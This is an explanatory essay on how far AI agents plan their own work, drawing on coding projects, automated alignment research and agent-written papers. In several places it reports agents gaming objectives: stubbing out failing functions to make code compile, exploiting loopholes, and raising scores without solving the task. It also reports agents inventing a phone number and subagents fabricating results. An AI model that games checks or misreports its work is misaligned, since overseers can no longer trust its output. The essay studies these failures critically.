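In another experiment in the same paper, more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The researchers then added general advice to the prompt, including a reminder to convert finished files to images and check the layout. The share of agents that looked at their finished work rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and experts preferred GPT-5's work five percentage points more often. Most office workers would look over a document before sending it without being told to, but GPT-5 mostly didn't make this a subgoal until the prompt included the reminder, even though it was able to check its work.

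### An app and a compiler

Agents seem to plan far better than this in large software projects, where they work for days from a short brief and produce something that might have taken a team months. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten long, messy projects of this kind and adds a new one. In the new project, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to make a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

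The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The researchers had first spent about eight hours on setup and done two practice runs. They stepped in five times during the real run, four times because of Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold and once because the agent couldn't find login details it had already received.

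Development cost $25, and checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975. Partway through the wait, the agent handed these checks to subagents and started keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Nobody had asked it to do this or to save money, so this is a small example of an agent setting its own subgoal.

The agent also made up a phone number when an Apple form required one, although it had asked for help with the login details. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

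Although the brief was short, Apple's submission process specifies what a developer must supply, so the agent didn't have to invent most of the plan. It still had to find out how to do each step, which is hard. Apple never rejected the app, so the agent never had to revise its plan.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger project from early 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, assigned 16 Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a computer can run. It had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents succeeded after nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, producing 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

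Carlini used no orchestrator. He prompted each agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work and decide what to do next. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file that stopped the others from taking it, and it usually chose the "next most obvious" problem. When it got stuck, it often kept a list of failed approaches. The agents chose their own tasks, but what was obvious depended heavily on the tests, which took most of Carlini's effort. He collected existing test suites for compilers and wrote new checks whenever he saw the agents making mistakes. He says the checks have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

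The arrangement worked well as long as there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini then used a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the selected files, and further runs could narrow it down. This let each agent work on a different bug.

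When the tests no longer divided the work into subtasks, Carlini did so himself. The problem was partly coordination, though, and a single agent might have slowly worked through the kernel's bugs by itself. Carlini also chose the agents' specialist roles, assigning one to remove duplicate code, for example, and another to handle documentation.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Toward the end, new features often broke old ones. In a review reported by Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more now that AI can automate implementation.

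### Planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, tried to get agents to do more of the planning. In January 2026 it had hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write a web browser from scratch in about a week. According to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of one of Cursor's posts, the job had overwhelmed a single agent.

Cursor had also tried a flat group, in which agents with equal roles coordinated through shared files. ZenML, which keeps a database of such projects, gives two reasons why this failed. The first was locking, which stops two agents from changing the same thing at once but makes the others wait. Kapoor and colleagues report that the group ended up doing the work of only two or three agents. The second reason was that the agents avoided risk. Without a leader, no agent has to take on the hardest part of the job, so each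 might keep to small, safe changes.

The design that worked has separate roles, and it runs in cycles:

1. A root planner takes the overall aim and divides it into areas, which it hands to subplanners.
2. The subplanners divide their areas into tasks. A planner can split an area again if it is still too large.
3. Each worker takes one task and completes it, without having to think about the rest of the project.
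4. At the end of the cycle, a judge decides whether the project is complete. If it isn't, the planners start again.

Language models fill all of these roles. Workers don't need to negotiate over who does what, and the hard parts get assigned. Carlini's flat group probably avoided Cursor's problems for so long because his tests divided the job into many independent pieces, which is part of a planner's work.

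The browser is the best evidence among these large software projects that agents can write their own task list. People chose the agents' roles and the goal, and Kapoor and colleagues describe the human involvement after that as setup only. The agents wrote over a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites.

Still, the browser was far from ready for ordinary use, and one person who tried to build it from the published code reported 32 errors. It is hard to tell from this how good the planning was. Browsers are also familiar programs with detailed public standards, so the planners had plenty to draw on. The cost is uncertain too. Kapoor and colleagues put it at $10,000 to $50,000 for about three billion tokens, but the Cursor post quoted by Willison (2026) mentions trillions of tokens, which would cost far more.

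### Copying an existing program

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

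Sumner made the main decisions before any agent wrote code. He chose to replace the whole program at once and to keep the new version as close as possible to the old one. He then spent about three hours talking to Claude about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for the other agents. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

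From there, the work ran as a series of loops, with up to 64 agents at a time. One agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The first loops went through the files, the next through about 16,000 Rust compiler errors, and later ones through the failing tests. Bun's existing test suite, with over a million individual checks, worked on the new version without changes because it was written in a third language.

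Sumner watched the loops for most of the 11 days and had Claude edit them when something went wrong. At one point he wanted every part of the program to compile, and the agents met this subgoal by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which defeated its purpose. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

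Sumner works for Anthropic and was using a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so he isn't a neutral source. He says Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner says his team has fixed.

### How much of the plan was already there

The Bun port is weak evidence that agents can plan months of work. The agents had a list of files, then a list of compiler errors, then a list of failing tests. Each item was a ready-made subgoal with a clear way to check that it was done, and the agents never had to decide what Bun should do. An engineer at Cloudflare had a similar advantage when he used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, for about $1,100. Kapoor and colleagues note that Next.js already had test suites and that another existing tool provided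 much of the functionality.

Engineers also work from test suites, and nobody takes that as a sign that they can't plan. A compiler's test suite defines which programs the compiler must handle, but it doesn't contain a design for 100,000 lines of code, and Carlini specified only parts of the design himself. His agents had to do the difficult work of decomposition, dividing the compiler into components and tracing each failure to its cause. Kapoor and colleagues call the compiler and the browser strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on well-specified tasks, which seems right.

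What the tests spared the agents was deciding what was worth doing and noticing when they had gone wrong. Some of the other projects in Kapoor and colleagues' survey left more of this to the agent. In one, researchers asked two programming agents to train a transformer, a type of neural network, to work like a general-purpose computer. When the agents had to manage alone, both exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem. With a person guiding it, Claude Code succeeded, and its model could even handle kinds of computation that had not been in its training. This comes close to a direct test of how much a person's guidance adds, although it is only one project. (The team behind the iPhone app later gave agents more freedom still, in research experiments that ended with rejected papers.)

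Agents can also fail at office tasks for reasons unrelated to planning, such as being unable to operate a website's editor. A researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, gave agents three pieces of his own work, including moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents struggled with basic clicking and formatting, and they made up data.

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave an agent a broader aim when they put it in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. It had to manage stock, prices and customers with no list of tasks. The first version lost a substantial amount of money, partly through poor planning and partly because it gave too many discounts. The second, with newer models, made a profit in some weeks, though journalists from the Wall Street Journal talked it into giving away stock. Andon Labs has since given an agent a three-year lease on a real store,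 where it also hires the staff. Even with an aim this broad, an agent running a shop can judge its progress by checking each week whether the shop is making money.

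## Research with a score to raise

Some research problems come with a score that measures progress, as weekly profit does for the shop, and an agent can often get that score within an hour. Several groups have given agents such problems, which belong to level (b) of the five levels of specification. The agents choose their own hypotheses and experiments, and a program scores each attempt.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

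In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. It addressed the problem that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model teach a stronger one.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion, both from the Qwen family of open models. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The teacher labels a set of examples, many of them incorrectly, and the student learns from those labels. If the student copies the teacher, it learns the mistakes too. The aim is a training method that makes the student better than its teacher without using any labels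 known to be correct.

The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If the teacher scores *w*, the student scores *s*, and the same student would score *c* after training on correct labels, then PGR = (*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*). Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and training on correct labels would bring the student to 80%. A method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

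Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, a common store of code, and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions, with no limit on submissions.

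One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps, and reached 0.68. A stranger method reached 0.75 by keeping the examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped the texts internally. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

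The comparison with people is lopsided, since the two researchers put in far fewer hours and only tuned existing methods. The agents could also check their work against the same test set repeatedly, so part of the 0.97 may be luck or a close fit to that set. The tests on new data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

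The researchers then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own production training system. The method gained half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect they set up the trial badly, because they tried only one simple way to draw out the model's own preferences. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can search for ways to raise a given score, but much weaker evidence that they learned something general about weak teachers.

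### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten problems instead of one. Each was a known way for a model to misbehave, such as deceiving people, agreeing with a user's false belief, or complying with a disguised harmful request. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to train the behavior out of a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

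The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. They took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it left any one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

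For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people never saw a score and couldn't revise anything, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, so the human result was very easy to beat. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The agents' advantage may have come more from testing and refining than from better first ideas.

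The follow-up also returned to production models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, and brought its alignment score to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but the agent worked directly on the large model and didn't have to carry a method over from a small one. The 65% score also came from the same kind of audit the agent had been trying to do better on, and it covers only the ten failures. The paper version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is more modest than the original post's.

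### Whether agents need a direction

In the April experiment, each of the nine agents received a different, deliberately vague starting point. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine got no directions. Its agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and reached a lower final PGR, though Anthropic says it was still almost three times the human one.

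More detailed guidance made the agents do worse. In early trials, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Many sounded sensible but failed, and the pool still leaned heavily towards self-training. A fixed workflow also hurt results, because it made agents go straight from a plan to a full experiment. Without one, they would first run a small test of any assumption they weren't sure about. Wen and colleagues saw these patterns in many development runs but didn't confirm them at full scale.

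In April, vague, varied directions worked better than detailed ones or none. The August results fit this pattern less well. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's written proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. The agents with a proposal had to implement it first but could later drop it.

In a test on the problem of models complying with disguised harmful requests, the researchers also gave some teams five different human proposals, one for each agent. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 attempts. The teams with no proposal ended with the highest scores, by a margin small enough to be chance.

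The results may disagree because the April result rests on one team of nine in each condition. The August agents also ran on a newer model, and all of them, with or without a proposal, began with a survey of published methods compiled by other agents, so even the "unguided" agents had read many human ideas. For the failure in which models give in to a user's false belief, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach. Without the survey, the share of the gap closed on this failure fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although that compares only single runs. Chen and colleagues say their test doesn't show whether human ideas help. It does suggest that an agent that has read the literature and can use a score to correct its course can pick a starting point about as well as a specialist can.

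*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, February 2026) looked at breadth more directly. The benchmark tested existing research agents on eight machine-learning problems, such as learning from very few examples or protecting the privacy of training data. The researchers converted every version of an agent's code into a list of numbers that reflects its structure, then measured how far the versions lay, on average, from their common center. Agents that explored broadly got better results, and on several tasks a wider spread went with larger improvements.

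Chen and colleagues found no such link between the variety of methods and progress. The two measures differ, since two pieces of code can look different and implement the same idea. A correlation also can't show that breadth caused the improvement, because a more capable agent may get more of its different ideas to run. Breadth probably matters most when the agents' first guess is likely to be wrong, and that guess may often be right when they have a good survey of the field.

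People did more in the April work than propose research directions. They also chose the problem, defined PGR, picked models with a large gap between them and balanced the data so that obvious shortcuts wouldn't work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), described proposing directions as the only meaningful human role. That leaves out the other work and overrates the directions, since agents without them still did far better than the two researchers.

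### When the experiment doesn't run

Agents do much worse on other benchmarks. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five well-regarded conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. They left the data, the older methods and the scoring program, and the agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. In the main test, published in February 2026, an agent running on GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 for each run. It beat the best older method in one of 15 runs. In that run, on a task about explaining predictions from time-series data, it also beat the original paper's method, by 0.589 to 0.463.

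Many runs failed before the experiment finished, so the agent had no score by which to judge its idea. In one, it sent more than 55 messages while checking on a training job, without noticing that the job had hung. In another, it saw empty logs from three jobs, assumed they had failed, and canceled them all after 52 minutes.

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of each paper's own method to test whether it lacked ideas or the skill to carry them out. Most of the runs that produced valid results still fell short of the older methods, and the researchers concluded that execution was the larger problem. That seems right for the reinforcement learning task, where the agent wrote a faithful plan but the part meant to generate training data never produced any. But the description helped a lot on a task with materials-science texts, where the agent reached 83% of the paper's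 result with it, compared with 49% in its best run without it.

GPT-5's methods also varied little. In over 20 runs on one task, every method followed the same recipe under a different name, and the agent often seemed to take its approach from the older code it had been given. Two commercial coding agents had similar problems. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reached 24% of the papers' results on average, and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex reached 62%.

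*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding et al., 2026) turned 51 AI papers into 461 tasks, each with a research question and incomplete code. The agents, which included OpenHands and IterativeAgent, scored 20% to 35% on single aspects such as experimental design, but they produced a complete, working experiment only 0.5% of the time. Low scores on the parts can easily produce a rate this low. For example, if an agent gets each of four parts right 30% of the time, independently, it gets all four right in less than 1% of its attempts. The paper went through review for a 2026 conference, so most of the models tested are probably from 2025 or earlier.

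Anthropic's agents did so much better partly because they ran on newer models. They also had much more time, code that already worked, and other agents to borrow from. And Anthropic reported the best of many attempts, while *ResearchGym* counted every run.

### Why a score makes self-direction easier

When an agent has a score to raise, it doesn't have to be good at choosing which ideas to try. If only 2% of its ideas work but it can test 150 of them, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%, assuming the ideas are independent. A researcher whose ideas work 20% of the time but who can test only four has a 59% chance. Anthropic similarly suggests that the volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. Wen and colleagues go further and ask whether research needs taste at all, or just diversity.

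Trying many ideas works only if something identifies which one succeeded. Without a score, the agent has 150 write-ups, most of them wrong, and someone has to read them all. The ideas are also far from independent. If all 150 are versions of self-training, they may all fail together, which is a good reason to have agents try different approaches.

The score also defines what the requester wants, at least for the experiment, and lets the agent see when a subgoal has failed. It can help decide when to stop, since the August runs ended once progress leveled off or the 48 hours were up. An agent that picks a bad direction loses half an hour, while a person who picks a bad thesis topic may lose a year and might not find out until someone else reads the thesis.

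The agents did make some judgments of their own. Wen and colleagues compare them with a simpler search program that keeps ideas with high scores and varies them at random. If a training run goes wrong because of a bad setting, that program may abandon the whole approach. An agent can read the logs, fix the setting and try again. It has to decide whether the idea or the execution was at fault, which the score alone can't tell it. (Anthropic has also tested separately how well its models choose the next step in a research project.)

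The advantage shrinks as experiments get slower. If each attempt took a week instead of half an hour, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem for alignment, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days.

### Who chose the mathematics problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. They cover 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI says they solve hundreds of open questions. This is the most striking recent case of a model doing research, so it matters whether the model also decided what to work on.

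OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems as part of an evaluation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Press accounts don't explain how OpenAI compiled the list of problems. Employees then picked out and grouped the results they considered especially significant, as Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports. People therefore chose both the problems and the results to highlight. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 problems doesn't give a success rate, because one problem can lead to several manuscripts.

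Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to what OpenAI told Scientific American, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model therefore seems to have had a great deal of freedom in how it reached each result. The average result took computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. To prove a hard theorem, a mathematician has to find smaller statements that would lead to it, try to prove those, and drop the ones that don't help. A model that does this alone is setting subgoals at a very high level.

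OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, though, and a prompt can contain much of a plan. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about solving problems with one agent and one prompt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* also notes exceptions to the usual procedure, including the work on the Riemann zeta function.

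Proofs have something like an automatic score, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in the language Lean. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. A check made afterwards helps readers, but the agent can't use it as a score while it works. Lean also can't show whether a theorem is new or was worth proving.

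### How much research fits this form

One reply is that people can set up a large share of useful research with a score, so it hardly matters whether agents can work without one. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. People would design the evaluations, agents would raise the scores, and researchers would have more time for vaguer problems. The August study partly supports this, because its ten failures are real concerns that already had public benchmarks.

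In mathematics, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems that working mathematicians proposed and an editorial board reviewed for interest. Serious attempts to solve each one have failed, and a computer can check any proposed solution. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* says the first problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory, where the organizers found the most questions that a computer could check. If agents work mostly on problems with scores, research in general could also lean towards fields with more checkable questions.

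Building a good score is also hard. Chen and colleagues ran one team against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but it closed 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model worse on a third.

Using several benchmarks together worked better but still had limits. For two failures, the researchers took methods from different places in the ranking and tested them in open-ended conversations. On deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. The agents' work to get from the middle of the ranking to the top brought no visible benefit, though four methods per failure are too few to rule out a small one. In both Anthropic studies, some agents also tried to raise the score without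 solving the problem, and the researchers excluded the cases they caught.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object that some important tasks in alignment research are too fuzzy to score and hard for people to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a laboratory might then wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. The August paper acknowledges that its results may not extend to such research.

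Even so, the reply is largely right about how useful agents can be. Much of engineering and applied science consists of making a number go up, and agents that can do this cheaply are valuable whether or not they can choose which number to raise. The reply tells us much less about whether agents can work from a broad aim, because a large part of that work is turning a vague worry into a good score, and people did that part in these studies. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would automatically build an evaluation from a few examples of a newly discovered failure, but they haven't built the tool yet.

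## Research questions graded by the people who asked them

When a research question has no score, someone has to read the agent's answer and judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose judges who had already spent months on the same question. The team gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't public yet and had it study the question and write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows a study it can't see. The core team, based mostly at Princeton University, also ran the iPhone app project.

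Most tests of AI research use an automatic score, which rules out open-ended questions. A few teams have instead sent agents' papers to conferences for blind review, where reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. Reviewers can judge any kind of question, but their decisions depend heavily on luck. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A team can also submit many papers and report only the one that was accepted.

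The researchers who asked the question know it far better than a reviewer who has only a few hours, and the agent can't have memorized their answer or look it up online. This setup also resembles how many forecasters expect agents to speed up AI research, with researchers handing over whole projects and judging the results. But each case takes days of experts' time, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers.

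### The two questions

One paper was about the personas of language models, which are stable patterns in a model's behavior. Training a model further on cheerful text changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a direction that makes the model more cheerful. The agent had to find out whether directions like this form a "trait space" in which people can measure, combine and control personas. It had to deliver a method for shifting behavior by changing weights, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and at least one test of a behavior it hadn't trained for.

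The other paper was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables. A hospital could give such a model the records and outcomes of past patients, along with the records of new patients, and get predictions without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the predictions may get worse without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that could detect a drop in accuracy without the correct answers for the new cases. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes, such as a laboratory switching units. It also had to rely on something specific to these models, so a method that worked equally well on ordinary ones wouldn't count.

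Both questions are at level (c), where the agent gets a question but no score. Kirgis and colleagues say the authors wrote them without hinting at promising paths, which is slightly overstated in the TabPFN case. The background text listed several special features of these models and warned that a detector that didn't use them was "leaving signal on the table", which steered the agent towards the model's internal workings.

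### Six days and $3,000

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with different companies' models. It had a computer with full web access, credit for renting GPUs (the chips used to train models), $3,000 for calls to Claude, and an initial time limit of five days. It could check its remaining money, computing and time at any time, hand work to subagents, and keep a research log.

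The agent could get feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. In pilot runs, agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers blocked the agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

Apart from logistics such as supplying passwords, people intervened three times, without telling the agents anything about the research itself. They first patched a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the session. The patch restarted the agent and pointed it back to its files, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some context each time. Next, when both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer still rejected, the researchers gave them a sixth day. Finally, the researchers asked for a clearer rewrite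 because the drafts were almost unreadable.

### Two rejections

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", with a self-rated confidence of 4 out of 5. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject", with a self-rated confidence of 5.

Africa couldn't see what the agent's method was for, because the paper's main result was that changing weights worked no better than activation steering with the same capacity. Activation steering adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

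Nguyen mainly objected that the agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this "proof by example". He agreed from his own experience that these signals fail, but their failure doesn't rule out others.

The TabPFN agent also offered an alarm that used only the model's outputs. Nguyen thought it repeated one of two published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data, beating two established detectors, but only 0.60 on real changes. The agent had written its own version of one of those detectors for the comparison, although the original code is public.

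There was some praise too. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' use of hundreds of GPU hours on real experiments without trouble. They said the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled their own early ideas. Africa thought one result in the Personas paper was worth having. Training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it misbehave much more widely, and the agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not. (The agent's own AI reviewer was less impressed and called this close to true by definition.)

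Engineering was the best part of the agents' work. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The logs contain no sign that either agent hid or misrepresented experiments to make its paper look better. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the orchestrator, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

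### How the plans shrank

The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It quickly tested the first, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two, so its exploration ended after about five hours. It also aimed to show that training a trait changes other behavior. When an early test found no such effect, it dropped this aim and used its compute to repeat the negative result with larger models.

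After its first review gave the paper 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments that the reviewer wanted. A comparison with a rival steering method, given the same training budget, then overturned the paper's main claim. In the extra day, the agent ran a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure and stopped. This was the closest either agent came to starting over, but it happened too late to allow another attempt.

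The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that the detector it had been trying to build couldn't exist, and committed to this conclusion 40 hours earlier than planned. It never changed course again, though it checked its work carefully. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error.

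Both agents began with their most ambitious idea and tested it on small data sets that they had made up or picked by hand. If a test like this detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that tests each idea once will discard a good idea 70% of the time. If it also works down from its boldest idea, it will tend to end up with one of its weakest. Neither agent used all its available computing power, so both could have run a larger test of the first idea.

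*DeepRewind* (2026) offers a way to measure part of this problem. It counts a commitment as premature if an agent accepts a claim that later evidence from the same run contradicts. The Personas agent's main claim seems to fit that description. But the measure would miss a good idea that an agent drops too early, because the agent then stops collecting evidence about it.

### Five recurring failures

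According to the team's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the researchers spent over a hundred hours analyzing the logs. They group the problems into five failure modes.

The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable paper needs. The Personas agent hand-picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured each one mainly by counting words from a list. Because the agent had trained the model on text typical of each trait, counting typical words could easily overstate its control over the model. Africa noted that the results no longer held when the agent went from five traits to ten.

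The agents were also uncreative when a research design fell short. After a weak result, they usually moved to a more modest claim rather than building a stronger test or looking at the question another way. Africa wrote that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The third failure was that neither agent abandoned its whole approach while there was time to try another, though both constantly backtracked locally by rerunning experiments and adding checks. The scaffold allowed them to start fresh by giving the question to a subagent with an empty context window. They rarely did this, although they routinely used subagents for other jobs.

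The agents also managed their resources badly. The TabPFN agent left 59% of its $3,000 unspent, although the researchers had encouraged it to use the money. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of what they can do in an hour because they learned from the writing of people, who work much more slowly.

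Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. Each had one paid review from refine.ink, the strongest of the outside tools, and one agent never used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when NeurIPS allows nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues blame the detail lost when the scaffold compacts a long history. That is a plausible reason for forgetting a page limit, but less so for the Personas agent dropping its exploration plan after only five hours. The agent probably thought it had seen enough.

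### Good criticism and poor revision

The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders. Africa complained that the traits looked hand-picked, and the reviewing subagent had also called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen objected to proof by example, and the subagent had similarly pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing else would work. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

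The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. One review of the Personas paper criticized a 40-line block of hedges rebutting imaginary reviewers. Part of the problem was that the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient review tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. It had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports even though the other reviewers were far more negative.

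Kirgis and colleagues call this a generator-verifier gap, meaning the models seem better at judging research than at producing it. If the judgments are accurate, developers could use them in reinforcement learning to train agents to do better research, and progress could be fast. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right just as often. The subagent was also too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" where the experts clearly rejected the work. A better test would mix agents' papers with good ones and see whether the AI reviewers can tell them apart.

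Agents can use some kinds of criticism. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agents adopted most of them. The criticism changed how the agent measured or compared things in every run. One agent ended up testing its measure against a strong baseline built from public data on terrain, surface water and drainage. But the criticism never changed an agent's choice of research question. The agents in the shadow evaluations also accepted advice about details much more readily than advice that would have meant starting again. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes agents that document a shortfall instead of fixing it.

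### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw or Claude was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same limits on time and money. They used a setting called "ultra", in which several agents work together under an orchestrator. To counter early stopping, they had another copy of Sol review the paper whenever the agent stopped with time and money left. The scaffold then sent the agent back to work with the review.

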